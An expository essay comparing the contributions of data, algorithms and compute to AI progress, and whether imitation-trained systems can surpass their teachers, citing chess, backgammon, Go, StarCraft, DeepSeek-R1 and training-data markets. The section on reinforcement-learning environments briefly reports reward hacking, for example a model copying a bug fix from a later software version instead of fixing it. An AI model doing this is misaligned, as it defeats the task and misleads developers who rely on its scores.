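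Mohri and colleagues predict from these and larger experiments that training on a whole 240-trillion-token archive could become better than filtering it at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is 10,000 times the compute of today's largest runs, so filtering should remain useful for some time. Their result also doesn't show that data stops mattering, because the strictest filter lost to a larger supply of text, which is also a data improvement. That filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so a long run had to repeat them many times.

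Scale could just as easily increase the share of progress due to data. The crossed experiment stopped shortly before it would have run out of text in its oldest dataset, OpenWebText. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁰ FLOPs would need about 18 billion tokens, or two passes through OpenWebText, and a run of 10²² would need about 20 passes. Earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes. At some point, a model trained on the old text might not be able to match the score of one trained on the new text with any amount of compute.

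### Loss and test scores

Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with almost everything, while in the crossed experiment the text mattered more. Scale is only one reason for the difference. The two studies also measured different things and covered different inventions. Every recipe in the crossed experiment was already a transformer, so it could not show the effect of replacing the LSTM.

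When researchers compare training datasets by models' loss on a fixed validation text, a dataset does better only by resembling that text. Suppose one model trains on forum posts and another on chemistry textbooks, and researchers measure both models' loss on unseen forum posts. The forum model might have a loss of 3.0 and the textbook model 3.4, which would make the textbooks look like worse data, even though the textbook model might score 60% on a chemistry exam and the forum model 35%.

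*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes this in a way that fits both kinds of result. The training data sets the curve that connects loss to abilities. A model's loss determines where it falls on that curve, and the scaling law, the relation between compute and loss, determines how much compute is needed to reach that point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same division when they swapped datasets and architectures, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

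Measuring only loss on the same text, as Gundlach and colleagues did, captures the compute needed to reach a point on a curve but leaves out any benefit from moving to a better curve. Test scores include both. The two measures also gave different rankings in the crossed experiment. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a later recipe called NeoX scored lower than GPT-2's on the tests but had lower loss on a held-out sample of educational web pages. The researchers suspect noise in the test scores. Mohri and colleagues also cite a study in which a quality filter improved test results without improving the loss on supposedly high-quality text.

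Ho and colleagues' estimate falls between the two. The models they studied were trained on different text, so data could affect the result, but mainly through how closely it resembled Wikipedia and the other test collections. A dataset that made models much better at mathematics might barely have changed the estimate.

Tests are the better measure of what people want from a model, but they are also biased. Recent collections use filters trained to find pages that improve measured performance, so some of the 12-fold gain may come from text that suits multiple-choice questions. Nobody has repeated the experiment with tests that could not have influenced the filters.

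### An architecture change at a larger scale

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested architectures by training 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter run takes about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, almost 5,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the crossed experiment, and costs roughly $100,000.

His main proposal is the Canon layer, which gives each token a weighted mixture of the information at its own position and the three before it. An ordinary transformer has to use attention even to look at the previous word. Canon layers add less than 0.2% to the number of parameters. In every setting he tried, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 tests than the best one without them. Adding the layers to the 8-billion-parameter model also let it reach the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer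 tokens, a compute-efficiency gain of roughly 1.4 times.

Changing the training text made a bigger difference. Allen-Zhu trained on Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia collection of filtered text and passages rewritten by language models. He cites Nvidia's own results for models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from other collections.

| Change, at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens | Gain in average test score | Tests |
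|---|---|---|
| Adding Canon layers | 0.8 | 13 |
| Allen-Zhu's better-tuned transformer instead of Nvidia's | 2.5 | 10 |
| Nemotron-CC instead of the DCLM collection | 3 | 10 |
| Nemotron-CC instead of FineWeb-Edu | 7 | 10 |

The averages cover different tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, a gap of seven points between two carefully prepared modern collections shows that the choice of text can matter a great deal at scales well beyond that of the crossed experiment. The gap is less useful for comparing data with algorithms in general, because Canon layers are one lightweight addition to an already good design, while Nemotron-CC is the product of an entire pipeline, including the models that rewrote the text. Careful tuning of an unchanged architecture also improved results about as much as switching from DCLM.

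Allen-Zhu's results also give supporters of algorithms a good reason to distrust small experiments. In an earlier study with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs mostly hid the benefit of Canon layers, even though those runs used nearly 80 times as much compute as the largest in the crossed experiment. The benefit was visible in a later study that used more tokens and better text, but he can't say which change revealed it. If it was the text, the value of this architecture depends on the data, and no fixed split of credit between data and architecture would be correct.

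Standard test scores can understate the value of an architecture, just as loss can understate the value of text. Allen-Zhu trained several linear models, which use a running memory of fixed size instead of attention, somewhat as an LSTM does. Most of them matched or beat the ordinary transformer on the 13-test average. He then gave the models a few people's birth years, separated by 500 unrelated tokens, and asked for one of the years. Every linear model did worse than the transformers of its size.

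### Do the numbers add up?

Byrnes roughly splits nanochat's savings into a factor of 8 from data and a factor of 5 from the learning algorithm, which agrees with the crossed experiment. The split also relies on test scores, so better text could contribute to the savings, and nanochat trained on selected educational pages, whereas GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit. The agreement adds little evidence, though, because nobody trained nanochat on GPT-2's text to check the split.

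Ho's view has shifted since 2024. Writing for Epoch AI, he now guesses that software, meaning algorithms and data together, improves efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone did this, since the two models don't look that different.

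He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements both played an important part, but he isn't sure that together they account for the total. He favours data as the explanation for recent progress because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An old invention whose value depends on scale provides no further gain when scale stays the same. New algorithms could also explain this improvement, particularly those used in post-training, which all of these experiments leave out.

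The crossed experiment's joint gain of 1.57-fold a year also falls well short of Ho's rate. It is about half the threefold rate that people usually take from his 2024 study, and far below tenfold. The experiment excluded synthetic data and examples written by paid experts, the kinds of data that Millidge emphasises most. It also excluded tokenisation and most of the benefit of scale. The missing progress could therefore come from either data or algorithms.

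### The experiment still to run

A convincing test would again pair old and new training recipes with old and new text in every combination, but at several much larger scales, to show whether each gain grows or shrinks with scale. It would include an LSTM tuned as carefully as the transformers. It would report the loss on several kinds of unseen text and the scores on difficult tests written after the training text was collected. One version would add synthetic data and expert examples, and count the compute and labour used to make them. Another would also include post-training.

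At Allen-Zhu's price, training 8-billion-parameter models on every combination of two recipes and two collections, with two learning rates for each combination, would cost about $800,000. Doing the same for all seven recipes and seven collections would cost nearly $10 million. A large AI company could afford either, and some may already have run something similar without publishing it.

Even with more money, the old dataset would be too small, because a trillion-token run would repeat OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens about 110 times. The researchers could cut the new collection to the same size, but that would test only its quality, not the benefit of the extra text that large models need. If they used the whole collection, the result would combine the effects of better text and more text. They would need to run both versions to find out how much of data's contribution comes from the quality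 of the text and how much from the quantity.

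## Whether systems can surpass the demonstrations they learn from

All the models in those experiments learned by imitating text, and the question was whether better text or a model better at imitating it helped more. A third position is that imitation itself limits what a system can do. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people is enough to do many tasks competently but probably not enough to become superhuman at important ones. They argue that a system has to learn from its own trials to do that. David Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*.

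### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton believe that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Human data also lacks the theorems that nobody has proved and the inventions that nobody has made.

Human ratings don't remove the limit set by human demonstrations, because a rater can reject a good idea without seeing its value. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from the results of a system's actions. For example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who only reads the recipe has to predict that. Other rewards could come from exam results, a user's resting heart rate or the measured strength of a new material.

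They add that a system that imitates people also learns their errors. A system trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond these explanations by running experiments, which a system that only imitates people can't do.

This position shares something with both sides of the dispute. Silver and Sutton call experience a new source of data, but the learner produces this data itself, and the data has to keep improving as the learner does. They expect any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data to fall behind, and they want researchers to revive and extend reinforcement learning algorithms.

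The essay is closer to a manifesto than a study. It gives no figures for its claim that progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing". It also combines the claim that imitators can't surpass their teachers with the claim that systems learning from their own trials can, though each needs separate evidence.

### Small mistakes in long tasks

An imitator can do much worse than its teacher even if it copies almost perfectly. The autopilot in *Learning to Fly* had this problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad it can get. Suppose a learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. If the task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

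learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + εT².

One factor of T arises because the learner can make a mistake at any of T steps. The other arises because one mistake can put the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to copy and may go wrong at every remaining step.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the added cost is at most 0.001 × 100² = 10. A learner that copies correctly 99.9% of the time could therefore go wrong on about ten of the 100 steps. For a 200-step task, the bound is 40.

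In most tasks, the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the square of the task's length, but in some it does grow that fast. In an example that Ross and colleagues cite, the learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and their formula gives an average of about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps. The average would be 0.1 if one mistake did not lead to others.

Their remedy is a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner attempts the task, and the expert records the right action for each situation that the learner reached. The learner then retrains on all the examples collected so far and tries again. After enough rounds, the added cost is roughly

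u × εT,

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover almost at once, u is about 1 and the added cost is about 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. If the mistake is driving off a cliff, u is close to T and the bound is back to about 10. The two bounds also use different error rates. The ε in the second is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, where copying the expert may be harder.

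DAgger can use an ordinary imitation method and change only the examples, so most of its benefit comes from better data. The useful examples show how to recover from the learner's own mistakes, which an expert who never makes those mistakes will never demonstrate. Foster and colleagues later showed that plain imitation can also avoid the penalty for longer tasks under certain conditions, including training with logarithmic loss, as language models do.

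This theory only partly supports Silver and Sutton. It gives a good reason for a learner to practise, but the expert still supplies every answer. The bounds limit how far the learner can fall behind the expert, but they don't show whether it can surpass the expert.

### Better than any of its teachers

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers to predict the next move in games from the chess site Lichess. The first model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, the second's from players up to 1300, and the third's from players up to 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or a picture of the board. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above every player they had learned from.

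Suppose ten players face the same position. Each has a 40% chance of playing the best move and a 10% chance of playing each of six bad moves. A model that copies them exactly also plays the best move 40% of the time. But a model that always plays the move it considers most likely finds the best move every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over six moves, each less likely than the best one.

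A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favors likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves with the probabilities it learned, and close to 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a perfect imitator can't surpass its best teacher at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores. The chess models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious harm.

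The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players vary less in their choices, which leaves fewer scattered mistakes to remove. They measured less variety in the games of the higher-rated groups. But two of the models stopped at about 1500, so the third may have reached a limit of the network. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

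Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the teachers share. If six of ten players fall for the same trap, the model will fall for it every time. Voting also fails when all the physicians at a hospital mistake one disease for another.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the chess effect "skill denoising" and describes two other ways for an imitator to surpass its teachers. With skill selection, a model follows whichever teacher is good at the question, so it might answer like a cardiologist about hearts and like a dermatologist about skin. With skill generalisation, it combines what different teachers know to answer a question that none of them could. Using simulated experts, Abreu and colleagues found that several kinds of diversity in the training data helped.

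The claim that imitators can't surpass their teachers is therefore false for any single teacher, but more plausible for everything the teachers know between them. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Backgammon

Backgammon programs by Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, provided an early comparison of learning by imitation and learning by trial and error. His Neurogammon learned from 400 games he had played against himself, using hand-designed features for concepts that experts consider important. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

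Tesauro then tried Sutton's temporal-difference learning method, in which a network plays both sides and estimates each side's chance of winning. If it gives White a 55% chance now and 62% after the next move, training raises the first estimate towards the second. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. No expert has to say which moves were good, because the results gradually affect the estimates for earlier positions too.

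The main test in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) was to train networks of the same design in both ways, without hand-designed features. Each match below had 10,000 games. Gammontool was an ordinary backgammon program from Sun Microsystems.

| | Network trained on an expert's choices | Network trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Over 15,000 positions | 200,000 games |
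| Wins against Gammontool | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| Wins against each other | 45% | 55% |

The imitator agreed with the expert's choice more often than the self-play network did on a set of test positions, but it won fewer games. Tesauro noticed that it copied the expert's patient style of blocking the opponent, which often led to complicated positions that it couldn't handle. The self-play network ran and attacked more often, and it had practised the positions that this style produced. Ross and colleagues later analysed the problem of imitators reaching situations they haven't learned to handle. Here, self-play solved it without an expert's corrections.

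The self-play network had far more data than the imitator. A typical game has 50 to 60 moves, so 200,000 games contain roughly ten million positions, several hundred times as many as the expert labelled. An imitator trained on ten million labelled positions might have won, so the comparison doesn't show that a network learns more from a game result than from an expert's choice. But no expert could have labelled that many positions, while the self-play network generated them in only two weeks on a workstation.

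The self-play network matched Neurogammon, winning 50% of 10,000 games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the self-play system produced TD-Gammon, which easily surpassed Neurogammon. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Human knowledge was still useful, but as a way to describe the board rather than as moves to copy.

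TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces. A few top players tried this and won tournaments, and then almost everyone switched. Averaging the experts' games could not have produced this advice, since the experts had agreed on the wrong move.

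Backgammon suits self-play unusually well. The dice force the learner into varied positions, and even random play eventually produces a winner. Tesauro warned that chess and Go lack these advantages, and that a program learning those games by playing itself might settle into a poor strategy that works only against itself.

### Go without human games

DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing itself. A version called AlphaGo Lee beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games.

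For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). A search then explores 1,600 continuations, guided by the network, and produces better move probabilities (π). The program plays the game to the end, records the winner (z) and adjusts the network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that discourages overfitting. The second part is the imitation objective again. The network copies an expert, but the expert is the same network with time to search. Once the network has learned the search's choices, the next search starts from a better network and finds stronger moves. AlphaGo Zero thus turns computation into demonstrations slightly better than its own play, and keeps doing so.

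After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. This result is a poor measure of how much human data limits a program, because the two programs also had different networks and training methods. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used essentially the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started with human games and hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

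| Program | Used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |

On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Master gained 1,119 of those points, or 77%, while using human data. Dropping the human data can account for at most the remaining 327 points, and some of those may be due to other differences in training.

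In another experiment, Silver and colleagues held the data fixed by training four networks on the same self-play games. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the separate networks for choosing moves and predicting winners into one added about another 600. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, likewise credit the program's power and efficiency mainly to its algorithm. Go is therefore good evidence for the algorithm-centric view as well as for learning from trials.

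The most direct test of imitation compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained to predict moves from a database of human games, most of them by amateurs, and the other trained through self-play. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves and the self-play network 49.0%, but the self-play program was much stronger and beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to train. It also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

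Learning to predict people's moves and learning to win are therefore different goals, and beyond some point they conflict. A program that avoids the mistakes people make becomes worse at predicting their moves. This is a reason for caution about validation loss, which improves when a language model gets better at predicting what people wrote, including their errors. An imitator trained on professional games would have been a stronger comparison for self-play, but it still couldn't have learned moves that professionals don't play.

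### StarCraft

Learning from scratch worked badly in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and command an army in real time. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. Building aircraft and using them well takes a long series of correct actions, and a beginner who only gets halfway does worse than one who sticks to ground troops. A system that experiments randomly is therefore very unlikely to discover the strategy.

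*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, which was enough to rank it above 84% of human players. It then trained for 44 days against a league of other versions of itself and ended up above 99.8%. AlphaStar therefore surpassed most of the people it had copied, but only by combining imitation with trial and error.

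The DeepMind team also used shorter training runs on one map to measure how much the human games helped. In the ratings below, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for straying from the imitator's choices | 1,400 |
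| Same, also guided by strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program couldn't match the weakest built-in opponent. When it used them only as a starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to its score from imitation alone. The large gains came from keeping the program close to human strategies while it practised. This suggests that human games helped mainly by showing the program which strategies were worth trying. The version without human games might have improved with far more training, so the table doesn't prove that it could never have learned.

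Vinyals and colleagues also needed an algorithm that Go had not required. A program that plays only against its latest version can cycle through strategies, learning one that beats that version but loses to an older one. Their league of programs prevents this by bringing back earlier opponents and training some programs specifically to find weaknesses in others.

The three games suggest that demonstrations matter most when a beginner's attempts rarely earn a useful reward. Demonstrations don't determine the final level of skill if the game itself provides a way to score the results.

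### DeepSeek-R1

Language models face something like the StarCraft problem, because a random string of words will almost never be a correct proof. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model already trained on a large amount of human text. The model, called R1-Zero, received problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether it had used the required format.

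The method compares a group of attempts at one problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

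On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write longer solutions and to go back and check its work, although its reinforcement learning included no examples of this. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a case of self-generated data replacing experts' examples.

R1-Zero is less like AlphaGo Zero than its name suggests. It started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which included many worked solutions and examples of people correcting themselves. The "Zero" means only that it skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations.

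R1-Zero's solutions were also hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek trained on a few thousand readable demonstrations before reinforcement learning, then added further rounds of both kinds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. The initial demonstrations clearly improved readability, but R1's gain over R1-Zero can't be credited to them alone because R1 also went through the later rounds.

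DeepSeek then compared the two ways of improving a smaller model, Qwen-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of direct reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. On a set of programming problems, it scored 40.2% with reinforcement learning and 57.2% with imitation.

Demonstrations were therefore a much better choice for a developer with a small model and access to a strong one. This is good evidence for the data-centric view as practical advice. But the demonstrations were good because a larger model had learned by trial and error, so the result doesn't show where the next improvement beyond R1 would come from. The cost of distillation also excludes the cost of training R1.

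### New abilities or old ones?

If a model can learn only from attempts that sometimes succeed, reinforcement learning may just make it better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. Researchers test this with a score called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

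Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, however, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

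*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose to dozens or hundreds. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Distillation, by contrast, could give a smaller model ways of reasoning that it had lacked.

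One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and did find valid reasoning among the original models' answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. On that measure, the trained model kept its lead on mathematics problems even with many attempts.

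Another objection is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some kinds of logic puzzle that the starting model failed on every attempt. On tasks where the starting model was already good, the benefit was smaller and sometimes disappeared when both models were given many attempts. The starting model had learned from R1's demonstrations, so this result also came from a combination of imitation and trial and error.

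The dispute depends partly on what counts as having an ability. An untrained Go network gives every legal move some probability, so it would eventually play a perfect game given enough attempts, but nobody would say that AlphaGo Zero's training only brought out an ability it already had. It matters how many attempts a model would need without reinforcement learning. If it would need 20, the training has mostly saved the user some time, but if it would need a billion, it makes little practical difference whether the training found an old ability or added a new one.

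On this reading, Yue and colleagues' result is important but limited. The models they tested stayed close to what they had learned by imitation and lost some variety. The result doesn't show that longer training with better exploration must end the same way, and the games are evidence that it doesn't have to.

### Proofs that nobody had written

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, went well beyond its human demonstrations by learning from trials. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A formal proof spells out every step in a language the checker can verify, so a mistaken argument earns no reward however convincing it looks.

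Human proofs made up only about 0.1% of AlphaProof's total. They could still have mattered, since AlphaStar's results suggest that a small amount of human data can determine whether a system starts learning at all. Silver and Sutton don't report a version of AlphaProof trained without the human proofs.

In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems. No finished proofs existed for them to copy, so in the plainest sense they surpassed their demonstrations. But a new proof can combine known techniques, and Abreu and colleagues think imitation can also produce this kind of generalisation. Judging how much imitation contributed would require knowing how much of the training consisted of human mathematics and how much of the systems' own attempts, and the developers of leading models disclose little about this.

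Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting a stricter test. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, Ineffable uses reinforcement learning with no pre-training or human data. If this succeeds outside games, it would be strong evidence that demonstrations are unnecessary. The StarCraft results suggest that the hard part will be getting the first useful rewards.

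### Are verifiers data?

Supporters of both views cite reasoning models as evidence. Jack Morris, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, credits them to a new source of data, verifiers, while Beren Millidge credits an algorithmic advance that depends on data. Morris expects researchers to compete to find everything that a program can check, much as they once competed to download the web.

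The disagreement is smaller if the verifier counts as data and the update rule as part of the learning algorithm. The model's attempts are harder to classify, because they are training examples, but an algorithm produces them using compute. Morris's label leaves out the algorithm's role in producing them. A collection of photographs is the same for everyone who downloads it, but a compiler contains no solutions to copy, and a better learner gets more out of it.

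A useful way to assign credit for a breakthrough is to ask what was missing before it. In Go, the rules had always been a perfect verifier. Researchers lacked an algorithm that could turn wins and losses into stronger play and the computing power to run it, so the credit for AlphaGo Zero belongs mainly to the algorithm and compute.

For language models, mathematics problems with known answers were also plentiful, and the basic kind of reinforcement learning was decades old. Millidge argues that earlier models were too weak to earn any reward worth learning from. Better pre-trained models sometimes got the answer right, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward. If he is right, reasoning models began to surpass their demonstrations only once they had learned enough from them.

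## What each view predicts about the pace of progress

Each explanation of past progress implies a different limit on future progress. If data drives progress, the pace depends on how quickly people can find or make more of it, and at what price. Forecasters would then need to know the size and prices of the industry that now supplies models with examples to copy and tasks to practise on. If algorithms drive progress, the pace depends on new ideas, which anyone can copy once they are published. If compute does, the pace depends on chips and on investors' willingness to pay for them.

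### The price of expertise

Mercor, founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write and grade training material. The Information reports that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of this came from companies that build foundation models. In November, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

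Mercor is only one supplier. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading AI company spends roughly $1 billion a year on specialised training data. These companies spend much more on compute. According to The Decoder, OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025.

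The companies spend far more on compute than on data, but this split is a poor measure of how much each input contributes. A company can reuse a dataset in every later model, whereas it has to pay for compute each time. Data suppliers also struggle to expand without lowering their quality, so a company may not be able to buy as much good data as it wants.

Computation gets cheaper each year in a way that expert labour does not. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). If progress needs ever more hours of expert work, its cost will keep rising unless models take over some of that work.

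### What an environment contains

A growing share of the money goes to reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practises a task and receives a score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for a January 2026 Epoch AI article. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. For example, the environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a task might be to turn a file of raw sales figures into a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct table. Hundreds of tasks can share this environment. In programming, an environment often has just one task, such as fixing a bug in one version of a program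 so that it passes its tests.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 |

Since the compute usually costs more than the task, a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing if all its attempts get the same score. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

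The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. A model that is supposed to fix a bug might copy the fix from a later version of the software. It was hard to manage experts and check their work, but not especially hard to find them. One researcher asked how a company could be sure that its contractors weren't just using language models.

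In May 2025, Greenblatt left open whether people or programs made most environments. If people did, he expected a labour shortage to slow the growth of reinforcement learning. The interviews suggest that people were still essential in early 2026. But Mercor's growth suggests that the labour supply has expanded quickly, even if quality control has not kept up.

The investor Zhan argues in *The RL Environment Land Grab* that people will always build environments that models can game, and that lasting rewards have to come from the physical world, for example from measurements of new materials. This resembles Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience. If Zhan is right, physical experiments would limit the pace of progress, since a laboratory can't run a week-long test in a second.

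### When public text runs out

Web text is far cheaper than expert writing, but its supply is limited. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues forecast that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models would be training on roughly all public human-written text. Some later forecasts give a range of 2028 to 2031.

The date depends on how developers divide compute between model size and text. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a run that reads a whole archive once needs

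compute ≈ 6 × tokens² / (tokens per parameter).

The table below applies this to the 240-trillion-token web archive that Mohri and colleagues considered. It assumes that the largest runs use 10²⁶ FLOPs in late 2026 and that compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Tokens per parameter | Compute needed to read the archive once (FLOPs) | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the usual rule of thumb | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | Early 2030 |
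| 200 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | Autumn 2028 |
| 670, as in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model | 5 × 10²⁶ | Late 2027 |

The last row counts only the parameters that DeepSeek-V4 uses for each token, so the demand for small models that are cheap to run makes the date earlier. Training on all the data four times would delay each date by less than two years, because quadrupling the tokens raises the compute 16-fold.

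Filtering matters even more than these choices. The best tenth of the archive has 24 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion. A developer with standards that strict has in effect already run out of fresh web text and has to get the rest from repetition, looser filters or new sources. Greenblatt noted in 2025 that people often blamed a shortage of good text for disappointing results from larger pre-training runs. He added that the same evidence would fit if additional good text had become less useful.

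### Rewriting the web

Developers can extend their supply of training text by having a model rewrite existing text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues systematically compared ways to do this in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). In their standard experiment, they had a model with 1 billion parameters rewrite about 10.5 billion tokens of high-quality web pages. They then trained a new model of about the same size on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 tests.

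| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-quality web pages only | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-style passages | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as step-by-step tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems with solutions | 15.3 |
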